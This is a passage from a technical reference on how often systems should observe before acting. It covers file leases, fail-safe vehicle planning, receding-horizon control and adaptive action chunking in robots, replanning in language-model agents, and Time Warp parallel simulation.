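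A lease has the same effect as lookahead for its holder, because no one else can change the file without the holder's approval until the lease runs out. In Gray and Cheriton's system, several workstations can hold leases on the same file because they only read it. An agent that is about to change or delete something, however, needs an exclusive lease, which only one party can hold at a time.

Suppose the archiving agent gets an exclusive 30-second lease on the original reports. It needs at most 12 seconds to compare the copies with the originals and then delete the originals. The agent's clock and the server's may differ by up to 2 seconds. The agent must start within

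30 − 12 − 2 = 16 seconds

of the moment when the server grants the lease. If it starts after 20 seconds, it may still be deleting at 32 seconds. By then, a colleague may have saved a new version of one of the reports, and the agent would delete it. An agent that misses the 16-second limit should get a new lease before it starts.

The agent only learns of the lease when the server's message arrives, which shortens the usable time. Gray and Cheriton calculate the usable term as

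usable term = max(0, lease term − delivery time − clock allowance).

If the message takes one second to arrive, the agent has 15 seconds left to start. An agent that can't measure the delivery time can count from when it sent its request, because the server can't have granted the lease before that.

The 12 seconds must be a maximum, because if it were an average, about half of all runs would take longer. A program can also freeze after checking the time and resume after the lease has expired, so the lease prevents late deletions only if the server rejects them.

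Clock errors are dangerous in only one direction. If the server's clock runs fast or the agent's runs slow, the server may give someone else access while the agent still treats its lease as valid. The opposite errors only make the agent give up the lease early. If the server states the lease as a duration, the two clocks needn't show the same time of day, as long as we know how far they can drift apart during the lease.

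A server that crashes may lose its record of which leases it has granted. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy, the server stores only the longest term it has granted. After a restart, it blocks all changes for that long so that every old lease expires first.

A longer lease gives the agent more time, but it also makes everyone else wait longer if the agent crashes. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases already brought most of the benefit for file servers. They recorded one workstation's file accesses while it recompiled a program and counted 0.864 reads per second. At that rate, one request for a ten-second lease covers the read that prompts it and an average of 8.64 more, which cuts the messages for checking files to about a tenth. These messages had made up 30% of the server's traffic, so total traffic fell by 27%, to within 4.5% of what a lease without expiry would achieve. Because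 the recording covered only one workstation, the researchers estimated the effects of sharing from a mathematical model.

In that model, when several workstations share a file, a lease can reduce the server's load only if 2R/(SW) is greater than 1, where R is the number of reads per second by each workstation, W is the number of writes per second by each, and S is the number of workstations with a copy. With one read per second and ten copies, each workstation must write less than once every five seconds. A very short lease can be worse than none, because if it expires before it arrives, the holder gains nothing and others may still have to wait to make changes.

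An expiry time isn't always a lease. The internet's domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, attaches a "time to live" to each answer, but the owner can change the address before that time is up. Gray and Cheriton class such data as hints, and software that uses them must detect errors another way. A commitment to send a notification can also fail. In a later version of the Andrew file system, the server notified workstations when a file changed. If it couldn't reach a workstation, it allowed the change anyway, and the workstation might keep using the old file. Workstations contacted the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last.

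A lease also binds only those who go through the server that grants it. If a colleague can edit the archived reports through another program that ignores the lease, the agent has no guarantee that they will stay unchanged for its 16 seconds. Before relying on a lease, a designer therefore has to find every way somebody could change the files.

### Keeping a safe stop available

A moving car covers more ground while it waits for information, so it can act safely on a guarantee only if it can stop before the guarantee runs out.

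Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) takes 0.5 seconds to start braking and then slows by 5 m/s every second. It covers 10 metres before the brakes take effect and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If its sensors have confirmed that the next 80 metres are clear and will stay clear, it can travel 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds, before it must either have a new confirmation or start the stopping manoeuvre.

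The margin shrinks quickly as speed rises or braking weakens. At 25 m/s, the same car needs 75 metres to stop and has only 5 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.2 seconds. If a wet road reduces its braking to 3 m/s² at the original speed, it needs almost 77 metres and has about 3 metres to spare. A fixed rule such as "observe every second" would be safe on the dry road at 20 m/s but unsafe in the other two cases.

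In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff turn this into a general method. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable route based on what other road users will most likely do. A separate program calculates every position those road users could legally reach, and finds the latest point on the route from which the car can still avoid all those positions by braking or swerving. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state such as a standstill in a suitable place. The car may start on the proposed route only if the program has found both the safe part of the route and the emergency manoeuvre.

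The argument for safety works by induction. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe, and stays there until the program has verified a plan. From then on, it always has a verified plan that ends in a safe state. While the car carries out that plan, the program tries to verify the next one. If it succeeds, the car switches to the new plan. If it fails or takes too long, the car continues with the old plan, including the emergency manoeuvre at the end, so its safety never depends on the next attempt succeeding. The car can return to normal driving as soon as the program verifies a new plan.

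The archiving plan is similar in that the agent can stop at any point, even halfway through the deletion, without losing a report. This is only an analogy, and experiments with cars are not evidence that a software agent can stop safely.

The distance a car needs also depends on assumptions about other cars. When it follows another car, Pek and Althoff's formula subtracts that car's stopping distance from its own. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s and the car in front can brake at no more than 8 m/s², so it needs at least 25 metres to stop. The follower, which needs 50 metres to stop, must then keep a gap of 25 metres. But if the car in front crashes into stationary traffic and stops dead, that gap is too short.

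Pek and Althoff's guarantee covers only collisions that the automated car would cause, so a collision can still happen if another driver breaks the traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls this standard "legal safety". The guarantee also assumes that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they come into range, and that the car brakes and steers at least as well as calculated. An earlier method, in Althoff and Dolan's *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), similarly guaranteed safety only for the uncertainties and behaviours in its model.

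### Tests of fail-safe driving

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW test car, using foam dummies and simulated traffic. In one, they deliberately gave the car a bad planner that chose random speeds and made it swerve from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a dummy vehicle in its lane, and the emergency manoeuvre stopped it just in front. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard. The test car avoided it by swerving onto the hard shoulder, which it could start doing slightly later than braking. The car remained safe in all 127 experiments, but the researchers knew what kinds of danger to expect and used fairly simple situations.

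The researchers also tested how often the method would interrupt normal driving. A human drove a 17-kilometre route between Munich and a nearby town four times in afternoon traffic. The researchers ran recordings of the drives through their program, treating the driver's steering and speed as the proposed plan. They reported results for the drive with the most interventions. The program verified the driver's plan in 98.36% of 6,157 attempts and would have intervened in the other 101. If the attempts were evenly spaced, those 101 cover about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive.

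Pek and Althoff checked the 101 cases by hand and judged about half to be justified. Most of the justified ones arose because the driver was too close to the car in front. Among the 54 unjustified cases, 61% occurred because the program didn't include right-of-way rules and so allowed for movements that other drivers weren't entitled to make. In another 26%, the solver, the software that calculates the manoeuvre, failed to find one. The remaining 13% came from a single car that turned into a parking area outside the program's map, after which the program allowed for it driving anywhere. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

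Most of these errors came from a guarantee that was too cautious, since the program allowed for more movements than could really happen. Adding right-of-way rules would remove many needless interventions, but the program would then have to assume that other drivers will give way.

The recordings provide little evidence about accidents, because the program never controlled the car in real traffic and the researchers had no comparison with cars that lacked it. Their conclusion that the method could "drastically reduce accidents" rests on the safety argument and the staged experiments. The traffic recordings support the narrower claim that, on this route, a car could keep a verified way to stop without often interrupting a human driver.

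## Choosing how many steps to take between observations

Most systems have neither a lease on the things around them nor a verified way to stop, so they will sometimes act on outdated information, and the designer can only limit how much. The usual limit is the number of planned steps, k, that the system carries out before it observes again. If k is too large, the last steps rely on an old observation, but if it is too small, the system spends most of its time planning, and a robot may keep restarting a movement without finishing it.

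### Planning far ahead and acting briefly

Receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, separates the length of a plan from the number of steps the system takes before revising it. Engineers use it in chemical plants, vehicles and robots. The system repeats four steps:

1. It observes the current state.
2. It plans the next H steps.
3. It carries out the first k of them.
4. It discards the other H − k and starts again.

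H is the planning horizon and k is the execution horizon. A delivery robot might plan 20 steps down a corridor (H = 20), take 5 (k = 5), and then find a trolley in the way. It hasn't taken the other 15 steps, so it can plan a different route.

Planning steps that the system will throw away can be useful, because later steps affect which early ones make sense. A robot that plans only as far as grasping a cup may grip it in a way that prevents pouring. In *PACE*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies, which are programs that turn observations into actions, to plan between 10 and 50 steps, and let each one carry out 10 steps at a time. On six simulated tasks, average success rose from 57.2% with 10-step plans to 77.9% with 50-step plans, although the robot discarded four-fifths of each 50-step plan. When the policies carried out only 5 steps at a time, longer plans mostly made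 no difference or slightly reduced success.

Plans can also be too long. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that handle moving objects. In two simulated benchmarks, plans covering about one second of motion worked best. That was 25 steps in one benchmark and 30 in the other because they ran at different rates. The 50-step plans in the *PACE* tests also covered one second. This suggests choosing H in seconds rather than steps.

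### A simple model for choosing k

Suppose each round of observing and planning costs c, in whatever unit the designer uses for losses. The first step after an observation adds no further loss, because the information is fresh. Each later step costs r more than the one before, so the losses are 0, r, 2r and so on up to (k − 1)r, which add up to rk(k − 1)/2. Adding c and dividing by k gives

average loss per step = c/k + r(k − 1)/2.

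The first term falls as k grows, because more steps share the cost of planning. The second rises, because the information gets older. The slope of the curve is −c/k² + r/2, which is zero at

k = √(2c/r).

For c = 0.4 and r = 0.02, this gives √40, or about 6.3. The average loss is 0.1167 at k = 6 and 0.1171 at k = 7, so the best whole number is 6.

The curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. Any k from 5 to 8 comes within 3% of the minimum, so a rough estimate of c and r is enough. The loss is much higher at the extremes, reaching 0.40 at k = 1 and 0.21 at k = 20. Because of the square root, planning with a quarter of the resources only halves the best k, to about 3.

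The model assumes that losses build up gradually, so it doesn't apply to irreversible mistakes, which can ruin the task on the first step after a fresh observation. Irreversible actions need their own check, whatever the value of k.

It also assumes that r stays the same throughout the task. Suppose r is 0.005 while a robot arm moves through empty space and 0.2 while it fits two parts together, and the arm spends half its steps on each. The best single value of k is 3, which gives an average loss of 0.236. Using k = 13 in empty space and k = 2 for the fitting cuts the average loss by nearly a quarter, to 0.180.

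Finally, the model treats c as constant. In practice, a new plan may contradict the old one and disturb the movement. Planning time also sets a minimum for k. If a robot computes one plan at a time while moving, and each plan takes four steps to compute, it can't switch plans more often than every four steps.

### Why no fixed k suits every task

In action chunking, a form of receding-horizon control, a robot carries out the first k actions of each sequence, or chunk, that a vision-language-action model produces. The model imitates demonstrations, usually ones in which a person guided the robot, rather than searching for the best plan. Developers normally choose one k by trial and error and keep it for the whole task.

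Nie and colleagues tested this on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model that produced chunks of 50 steps. Average success was 48.8% with k = 5, 57.8% with k = 25 and 53.4% with k = 50. The best k varied widely between tasks. It was 8 for stacking two bowls and 37 for emptying a small bin into a large one.

When the robot had to press a bell, success peaked near k = 6, fell by almost 40 points around k = 25 and peaked again near k = 35. The formula above has only one lowest point, so it can't account for two peaks.

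One possible explanation is that success depends on when the observations happen as well as how many there are. In *Continue or Replan?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept k at 50 but varied the length of the first chunk, which shifted every later observation. They tried 50 timings for each RoboTwin task, and success averaged 93.7% with each task's best timing and 82.5% with its worst. They conclude that robots often fail because no observation falls just before a delicate stage.

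This is weak evidence, because the gap between the best and worst of 50 results is partly due to chance. On one task, placing a pair of shoes, success ranged from 80% to 92%. If all 50 timings were equally good and each had 100 independent trials, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 15 points on such a task.

### Letting the situation set k

Researchers have tried several signals for choosing k separately for each chunk. Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC) uses the policy's uncertainty about its actions. The policy generates several chunks from the same observation, and AAC measures how much they differ up to each step. The robot stops executing the chunk where the average difference rises most sharply, unless it would have barely moved by then.

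PACE, a method from Nie and colleagues, uses the planned movement. Robot arms tend to slow down before they grasp, place or release something, and a policy trained on demonstrations plans similar slowdowns. PACE calculates each arm's planned speed, smooths the curve and finds the first dip. A dip counts only if the speed first rises and then falls by at least a threshold derived from the demonstrations.

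Suppose the planned speed starts at 0.2, reaches 1.0 at step 12 and drops to 0.3 at step 20. The rise is 0.8 and the fall is 0.7. If the threshold is 0.5, the robot carries out 20 steps and then observes. If the speed had dropped only to 0.8, PACE would not count the dip, and the robot would carry out the whole chunk unless a large enough dip came later.

As a check on whether the dips mean anything, people who couldn't see PACE's choices marked the transitions between movements in videos of 89 successful runs. About 80% of the stopping points that PACE chose at dips fell within a tenth of a second of a marked transition. Between 42% and 46% of randomly timed stops would have done so.

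A robot can also learn to choose k by trial and error. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (DEHP; Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that uses the observation and the planned chunk to give a probability for each possible k. The network earns a reward only when the robot completes the task, and the policy that produces the actions stays the same. In a task with three pegs, the network often chose a k near 1 while the robot fitted the tightest peg, and larger values while the arm moved freely.

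Rewarding success alone can lead the network to replan too often, because the reward doesn't penalize extra calls to the policy. Xu and colleagues address this in their Bernoulli-Continuation Policy (BCP). In their simulated tests, BCP selects whether to continue or replan every 5 steps from step 15 to step 45. If the probability of continuing is 0.9 at each of these seven points, the robot carries out the full 50 steps with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

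BCP adjusts the reward by comparing the number of policy calls with the number made by a robot using a fixed k. If the fixed version needs 6 calls, a success with 5 calls gets a reward of about 1.13 and a success with 8 gets about 0.92. A failure gets zero, so extra calls still increase the reward when they turn a failure into a success.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, compare predicted outcomes rather than actions. Reaching for a cup from the left or the right takes different actions but can have the same result, while a tiny difference in action near contact can decide whether the grasp succeeds. In their method, CA3C, the policy generates three chunks, and a separate network predicts how the scene would change as the robot carried out each one. CA3C measures how much of the predicted change differs between the three. If this share starts to rise faster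 at some step, the robot stops there and observes again. Otherwise it carries out the whole chunk. But all three predictions start from the same observation, so they can agree and still all be wrong if a person moves the cup.

### Adaptive methods against a well-chosen fixed k

The table shows some of the main simulation results. Only the AAC and PACE rows use the same policy and tasks, so success rates in the other rows aren't directly comparable.

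| Method and signal | Tasks | Fixed k used for comparison | Success with fixed k | Success with adaptive k | Extra computing per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC: action uncertainty | RoboTwin 2.0, 50 tasks | 25, the best of three | 57.8% | 59.1% | 19 more candidate chunks |
| PACE: movement phase | RoboTwin 2.0, 50 tasks | 25, the best of three | 57.8% | 64.2% | A short calculation |
| DEHP: learned from reward | Inserting three pegs | 6 | 71.5% | 93.2% | One pass through a small network |
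| DEHP: learned from reward | Attaching a table leg | 24, the best tested | 70.3% | 95.2% | One pass through a small network |
| BCP: learned from reward | RoboTwin 2.0, with a stronger policy | 50 | 89.9% | 93.9% | 2 milliseconds |
| CA3C: predicted outcomes | LIBERO-Plus, 24 tasks | 5 | 88.1% | 93.5% | 2 more chunks and 3 outcome predictions |

CA3C's advantage depends on the fixed k it is compared with. It gained 5.4 points over k = 5, but in a smaller test the same policy reached 92.9% with k fixed at either 8 or 10. That is 0.6 points below CA3C, a difference that could easily be chance. In a version of CA3C that only chose k, 68% of decisions were to carry out all 10 available steps, which helps explain why a fixed 10 did nearly as well. On a real robot, success rose from 67% to 72% over 100 attempts with each version, which could also be chance.

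PACE clearly beat the best single k across all 50 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4.2 to 8.9 points. But on the six tasks where Nie and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 50, using the best fixed k for each task did about as well, averaging 80.3% to PACE's 79.8%. Picking the best of 50 results overstates how well a fixed k would do, but PACE's main benefit may still be that nobody has to tune k for each task.

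The timing of observations also seems to matter. For each of the six tasks, the researchers rounded PACE's average k and used it as a fixed value. PACE succeeded more often than the fixed version on all six, by 1.6 to 10.6 points, although both averaged about the same number of steps between observations.

On three real-robot tasks, average success rose from 50.7% when the robots carried out whole chunks of 50 steps to 70.4% with PACE. For one of these tasks, placing objects on a plate, the researchers also tried smaller fixed values of k. PACE succeeded in 88% of attempts and k = 5 in 87%, so almost all of the gain came from replanning more often. But PACE needed 85% fewer policy calls per success than k = 5.

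DEHP shows the largest gains over fixed values that its researchers had tested against alternatives. Its success rate also fell less than the fixed version's when they added random errors to the robot's movements. At the highest error level, it completed the peg task in 61% of attempts, compared with 38% for k = 6. But all its tests were in simulation, and the policy received the objects' exact positions instead of camera images.

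BCP made slightly more policy calls than the fixed version, 5.6 per attempt instead of 5.4, but finished in fewer steps. Xu and colleagues estimate that the average attempt therefore took 10.24 seconds instead of 10.43. They also tried fixed values of 20, 30 and 40 and several other adaptive methods, nearly all of which brought small gains or made things worse. When a real robot had to hang a mug on a rack, the success rate was 44% with whole chunks, 48% with AAC and 84% with BCP. BCP needed 128 recorded attempts to learn k for this robot, while AAC and PACE don't need any.

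None of these methods changes the actions the policy proposes. In one failed attempt with PACE, a robot had to open a pencil case with one arm before inserting a pen with the other. PACE shortened k to 6 or 7 near the insertion, but the case was only partly open and each new chunk continued the same mistake. DEHP also had limited success at fitting a needle to a syringe, raising the success rate from 10% to 29%.

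### The case against always replanning sooner

Experiments with robots show that observing more often can lower the success rate, even when compute and time aren't a concern. The formula above doesn't account for this, since its optimum would be to observe after every step if planning took no compute or time. Nie and colleagues ran the robot model GR00T N1.7 on 40 simulated household tasks. With k = 2, it succeeded in 88.1% of attempts and used 78 policy calls per success. With k = 16, the full chunk, it succeeded in 94.5% and used about 10 calls. The objects in these tasks stay where they are until the robot moves them, so it isn't obvious why fresher information would lower the success rate.

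One reason to take more steps between observations is that successive plans may not fit together. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, one plan may start to the left and the next to the right. A robot that switches plans often may jerk back and forth instead of completing either movement.

Frequent replanning can also compound the errors of a policy that learned from demonstrations. A small mistake can put the robot in a position the demonstrations never covered, where the policy tends to make larger mistakes, and each new observation gives it another chance to react badly. As an invented example, suppose each reaction increases the robot's distance from the demonstrated path by 10%, and the motor controllers keep that distance steady between observations. Over 50 steps, replanning after every step multiplies the error by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, while replanning every 10 steps multiplies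 it by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. Zhao and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work from 2025 which found that chunking reduces such compounding errors compared with policies that produce one action at a time.

The risk calculations earlier in this reference instead favor fewer steps between observations, because they assume that feedback lets the system correct mistakes. Whether it can depends on how well the policy responds to feedback.

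Delay becomes a third problem when objects move. Li, Han and colleagues tested this with a robot arm picking a red cube off a conveyor belt. Some versions stopped to wait for each new chunk, while others computed the next chunk as the arm moved. With k = 10, the versions that waited succeeded in 20% of attempts, compared with 60% to 75% for those that kept moving. A smaller k makes the arm wait more often, and the cube keeps moving during each wait.

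Computing faster wasn't enough on its own. ABPolicy, which represents the movement as a smooth curve and fits each new curve to the last, got the best results. The method of Black and colleagues, which adjusts each new chunk to match the overlapping part of the old one, did as well as FASTER, even though in a separate test it took about 0.33 seconds to deliver its first new action and FASTER took about 0.1.

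The same study also gives evidence for replanning sooner. A version of π0.5 with 1,000 steps of task-specific training did best with k = 5, succeeding in 71% of attempts. A further round of training with k = 10 raised success from about 49% to between 64% and 69%, so changing k was at least as effective as more training.

A version with 5,000 training steps did best with k = 15, succeeding in 67% of attempts. It barely moved during the first steps of each chunk, so if it replanned too soon, it saw almost the same scene and planned the same slow start again. With k = 5, its successful attempts averaged 15 seconds and 61 policy calls, compared with 9 seconds and 12 calls for k = 15.

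AAC never beat the best fixed k in these tests. Generating extra chunks roughly doubled the wait for the first new action, from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds. The researchers also argue that action uncertainty is the wrong signal. Uncertainty is high when several actions are equally good, even though a new image wouldn't help the robot choose between them. It can be low just before the cube moves out of reach, because the policy is confident in a plan that will soon be outdated.

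Speeding up the robot's movements from 20 to 30 actions per second raised ABPolicy's success on the fast belt from 13% to 93%, because the robot finished each chunk sooner and the cube had less time to move. For moving objects, the designer therefore needs to limit the time between observations as well as the number of steps.

These experiments were small. The 13% and 93% success rates represent 2 and 14 successes out of 15, a difference too large to be chance. But the best results of the two π0.5 versions, 71% and 67%, represent 32 and 30 successes out of 45, which are too close to show that either version is better. The evidence supports a small k when the robot can compute while moving, its plans join smoothly, and new observations change those plans. Otherwise, a larger k may well be better.

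### Limited commitment in language-model planning

Language-model agents also have to decide how much of a plan to follow. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that agents usually choose whichever next action looks best at the moment, and so make early mistakes that they rarely undo. Writing out more reasoning doesn't help if the agent still judges each action by its immediate appeal. The researchers say that an agent needs to predict where its actions lead, use those predictions to choose its first action, and take only that action before planning again. They call this last requirement "limited commitment", where "commitment" means sticking to a plan rather than making a change in the outside world.

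A proof supports the argument. Suppose an agent scores possible actions by how good they look now, and prefers action A to action B. One can always construct an environment in which A leads nowhere and B leads to an arbitrarily large reward. Considering several promising sequences at once doesn't remove the problem, because the agent may still drop the right one after the first step. In some of these environments, predicting one step ahead is enough to avoid the trap. The proof shows how badly such an agent can do, but not how often real tasks contain such traps.

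The planner FLARE uses a language model to propose a few possible actions, then simulates sequences of up to three steps that begin with them. The model scores the sequences by comparing them, and each first action's value is based on the scores of the sequences that start with it. The agent takes the action with the highest value and repeats the process. In this report's terms, the prediction depth is 3 and the execution horizon is 1.

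The researchers tested FLARE on questions that an agent answers by following links between facts in a database. On the hardest of three question sets, it answered 71.8% correctly, averaged over four language models and two agent designs, compared with 59.8% for agents that chose one step at a time. Across the question sets, FLARE made its first mistake at step 3.2 on average, while the one-step agents made theirs at step 1.6. FLARE recovered from 30% of first mistakes, and the one-step agents recovered from 5%.

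The closest test of limited commitment used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that agents carry out through text commands. An agent that searched through possible futures but then followed its whole plan succeeded in 73.5% of tasks, while FLARE, which replans after each action, succeeded in 77.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to replanning, but FLARE also reuses earlier scores and narrows down the candidate actions, which could account for part of the gain if the other agent did neither. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but didn't replan in this way, nearly matched FLARE, at 77.4%.

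The models in the question tests included Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current ones. The facts also stayed the same while the agent worked, so replanning helped only by correcting the agent's own poor estimates. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often an agent should check a folder that other people are editing.

Planning after every action also takes many tokens and a lot of time. In a test of its components, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens to reach 74.9% accuracy. Without narrowing down the candidate actions, it needed 61,000 tokens for about the same accuracy. The desktop agent that Abhyankar and colleagues tested already spent most of its time planning and confirming. When c is this high, it is better under the formula to take several low-risk steps at once.

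Like the adaptive robot methods, the archiving agent varies k, making one copy before its first check and 49 before the next. The robot experiments don't show that varying k saves time or prevents errors for software agents, so a designer would have to test it on the actual task.

### Limiting uncertainty instead of steps

Sometimes a designer knows how much error the system can tolerate but not how many steps it will take to get there. Suppose a planetary rover estimates its position by counting wheel turns, and must stay within 0.5 metres of its planned route to avoid rocks. From time to time, it stops and compares camera images with a map, which brings the possible error down to 0.1 metres. Between these stops, slipping wheels add at most g metres of error for every metre driven. The rover can then drive

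(0.5 − 0.1)/g metres

before it has to check its position again. If g is 0.02 on firm ground, it can drive 20 metres. If g is 0.1 on sand, it can drive only 4. A fixed limit of 20 metres would be safe on firm ground but would allow an error of 2.1 metres on sand.

The limit also works when the ground changes. After 10 metres on firm ground, the possible error has grown from 0.1 to 0.3 metres. That leaves 0.2 metres before the limit, enough for 2 metres on sand.

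How quickly errors add up depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose each one-metre move has a typical error of 5 centimetres. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of moves, so after 16 moves it is 5 × √16 = 20 centimetres. If a worn wheel pushes the rover 5 centimetres the same way each time, the total error after 16 moves is 5 × 16 = 80 centimetres. A designer who isn't sure that errors cancel out should assume they don't.

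This limit is based on uncertainty about where the rover is, while AAC is based on uncertainty about what the robot should do. A policy can be certain about its next action and still be wrong about the world, so AAC's poor results on the conveyor belt aren't evidence against this kind of limit.

But the rover's estimate of its own error can also be wrong. If the wheels spin in loose sand and the software still calculates its error as if the ground were firm, the estimate stays small while the real error grows. The designer should therefore add a maximum distance that applies however small the estimated error is, and make the rover stop early if the motors draw more current than usual or the camera images stop changing.

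## Running ahead within a time window and undoing mistakes

A limit on steps or uncertainty restricts how much work a system does with outdated information, but some of that work may still be wrong. A system that can undo the wrong part can run further ahead. The classic way to do this in parallel simulation is Time Warp, which Jefferson described in *Virtual Time* (1985). Each process handles its events without waiting for a guarantee that no message with an earlier timestamp will arrive, and goes back to correct its work if one does. Jefferson calls this a kind of "lookahead", but it is speculative execution and needs no guaranteed delay.

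### Time Warp step by step

Each process has its own clock and keeps three records. Its input queue holds the messages it has received, including those it has already handled. Its state queue holds checkpoints. For simplicity, Jefferson assumes that the process saves one after every event. Its output queue holds an "antimessage" for each message it has sent, identical to the original except for a minus sign.

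The process handles its messages in timestamp order for as long as it has any. If a message arrives with a timestamp earlier than the process's clock, the process takes these steps:

1. It restores the last state it saved before that timestamp and deletes all later ones.
2. It sets its clock back to the timestamp.
3. It sends the antimessages for everything it sent after that point in simulated time.
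4. It handles the late message, and then handles the later events again.

Suppose a process simulating a warehouse has handled events at times 10, 14 and 18 when a message arrives from the depot about a delivery at time 12.

| Time | Event | Before the late message | After rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 pallets arrive | Stock 5; sends the depot a receipt | Not run again |
| 12 | 4 pallets arrive | Not yet known | Stock 9; sends the depot a receipt |
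| 14 | The shop orders 3 | Stock 2; sends the shop 3 pallets | Stock 6; sends the shop 3 pallets |
| 18 | The shop orders 4 | Stock 2; asks the factory for more | Stock 2; sends the shop 4 pallets |

The warehouse restores the state it saved after the event at 10, when it had five pallets. It lets the receipt it sent at 10 stand but cancels the messages it sent at 14 and 18. It then handles the events at 12, 14 and 18 in order. The final stock is two pallets both before and after the correction, so checking only the stock would not have revealed the mistake. Uncorrected, the mistake would have left the shop without its second order and led the factory to make pallets that nobody needed.

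The effect of an antimessage depends on whether the recipient has already handled the original message. Suppose the shop's clock is at 15 and the first three pallets are due there at 16. The shop hasn't handled that message yet, so the message and its antimessage delete each other in the shop's input queue. The factory's clock is at 25 and it has already handled the request, timestamped 19, so it too has to roll back to 19 and cancel whatever it sent from then on. If an antimessage overtakes its message on the network, it waits in the queue until the message arrives.

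One late message can set off a chain of rollbacks, but none can go back further than time 12. Every message takes effect at a later simulated time than it was sent, so each rollback starts at a later simulated time than the one that caused it. In the worst case, all the processes go back to 12 and restart.

The warehouse cancelled the shop's three pallets and then sent exactly the same message again. "Lazy cancellation" avoids this by waiting for the second run and sending the antimessage only if that run doesn't produce the same message. But this leaves a wrong message in circulation for longer. Ferscha and Tripathi cite an analysis showing that, with N processors, either policy can be N times faster than the other in extreme cases. In experiments, lazy cancellation did slightly better for some kinds of simulation.

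### Global virtual time

A process that might have to roll back at any moment could never delete a checkpoint or print a result. Time Warp therefore needs to know how far back a rollback could still reach. Jefferson calls this limit global virtual time, or GVT, and defines it as

GVT = the minimum of all the processes' clocks and the send times of all messages that their recipients haven't yet handled.

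In the example, the warehouse's clock is at 18, the shop's at 15, the factory's at 25 and the depot's at 10, so GVT is 10. If the depot's clock moves to 16 while its message about the delivery at 12 is still on the network, the lowest clock is the shop's, at 15, but GVT stays at 10 because the depot sent the message at 10. If the warehouse checked only the clocks, it might delete the checkpoint from time 10 and then need it when the message arrived.

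Jefferson uses the send time because a process that runs out of memory may return a message to its sender, which then has to roll back to the time it sent the message. Fujimoto's *Time Warp Local Control* instead uses the timestamps of unhandled messages, which would give 12 in this example.

Individual clocks can jump backwards, but GVT never falls. Everything before it is therefore final, and Time Warp uses this in several ways:

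- **Output.** The system carries out a command to an outside device only when GVT has passed the command's timestamp. Jefferson's examples of irreversible actions are dispensing money and launching a missile. If the warehouse's request at 18 had gone to a real factory, the system would still have been holding it when the late message arrived, and would have cancelled it.
- **Old checkpoints.** Each process can delete all the states it saved before GVT except the most recent. With checkpoints at 10, 12, 14 and 18 and GVT at 13, the warehouse can delete only the one from 10, because a message for 13 would still require the one from 12.
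- **Errors.** A program may crash only because it handled events in the wrong order, and a rollback would then remove the crash. The system therefore reports an error only when GVT has passed it.

Finding the exact value of GVT would mean stopping every process at once, so the system uses a slightly outdated estimate. This is safe because the true value can only be the same or higher. Updating the estimate more often releases output and memory sooner but takes more processor time. The slowest process can delay output from all the others, because no output can be released until GVT passes its timestamp.

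### When running ahead pays off

Jefferson argued that work lost in a rollback shouldn't count as overhead of Time Warp. A process that waited for a guarantee would have done nothing in that time, so the only overhead comes from saving states, rolling back and sending antimessages. He also expected rollbacks to be fairly rare and short, because most messages would arrive in time and most late ones would be only slightly late, but he had not yet tested this in 1985.

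In a later history of Time Warp, Jefferson reports that it ran a simulation with 250 million processes on almost 2 million processor cores. Pellegrini and Quaglia (2017) also call the method extremely scalable, but they cite the same 2013 experiment.

Lost work can still do harm, however, because a process that runs too far ahead can send wrong messages to processes that would otherwise have done useful work. Those processes then work on the wrong events and later spend more time undoing them. To show this effect, Jones and Das (1998), in *Combining Optimism Limiting Schemes in Time Warp Based Parallel Simulations*, modelled a 32-processor machine running 512 processes and sent 40% of all messages to a small, changing group of busy processes. Without any limit on running ahead, more than 99% of events ended in a rollback, and the 32 processors were much slower than a single one.

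### Limiting how far processes run ahead

The Moving Time Window method, which Sokol, Briscoe and Wieland published in 1988, lets processes handle only events that fall within a fixed distance of GVT. With GVT at 10 and a window of 5, the warehouse may handle events before time 15, so it handles those at 10 and 14, but the one at 18 has to wait. When the message for 12 arrives, the warehouse redoes only the event at 14, and the factory has nothing to undo because it never received a request. If no late message had come, the warehouse would have delayed the event at 18 unnecessarily.

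Unlike a conservative window, this one limits the damage from a late message rather than preventing it. It also limits how many checkpoints each process has to keep.

Ferscha and Tripathi point out that the method works best when events are spread fairly evenly over simulated time. A window of 5 time units might contain 1,000 events for one process and none for another. Other researchers have therefore limited the number of events a process may handle beyond GVT. Designers must also decide when to move the window. Moving Time Window shifts it as soon as few events remain inside, while a related method, Bounded Time Warp, makes every process reach the edge before any may go further.

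A simulation can also let processes run ahead but stop them from passing on the results. Reynolds (1988), in *A Spectrum of Options for Parallel Simulation*, distinguishes "aggressiveness", which is handling events before it is certain that no earlier one will arrive, from "risk", which is sending messages based on that work to other processes. Time Warp does both. If a process is aggressive but takes no risk, its mistakes never reach other processes, so it can roll back by itself without sending antimessages.

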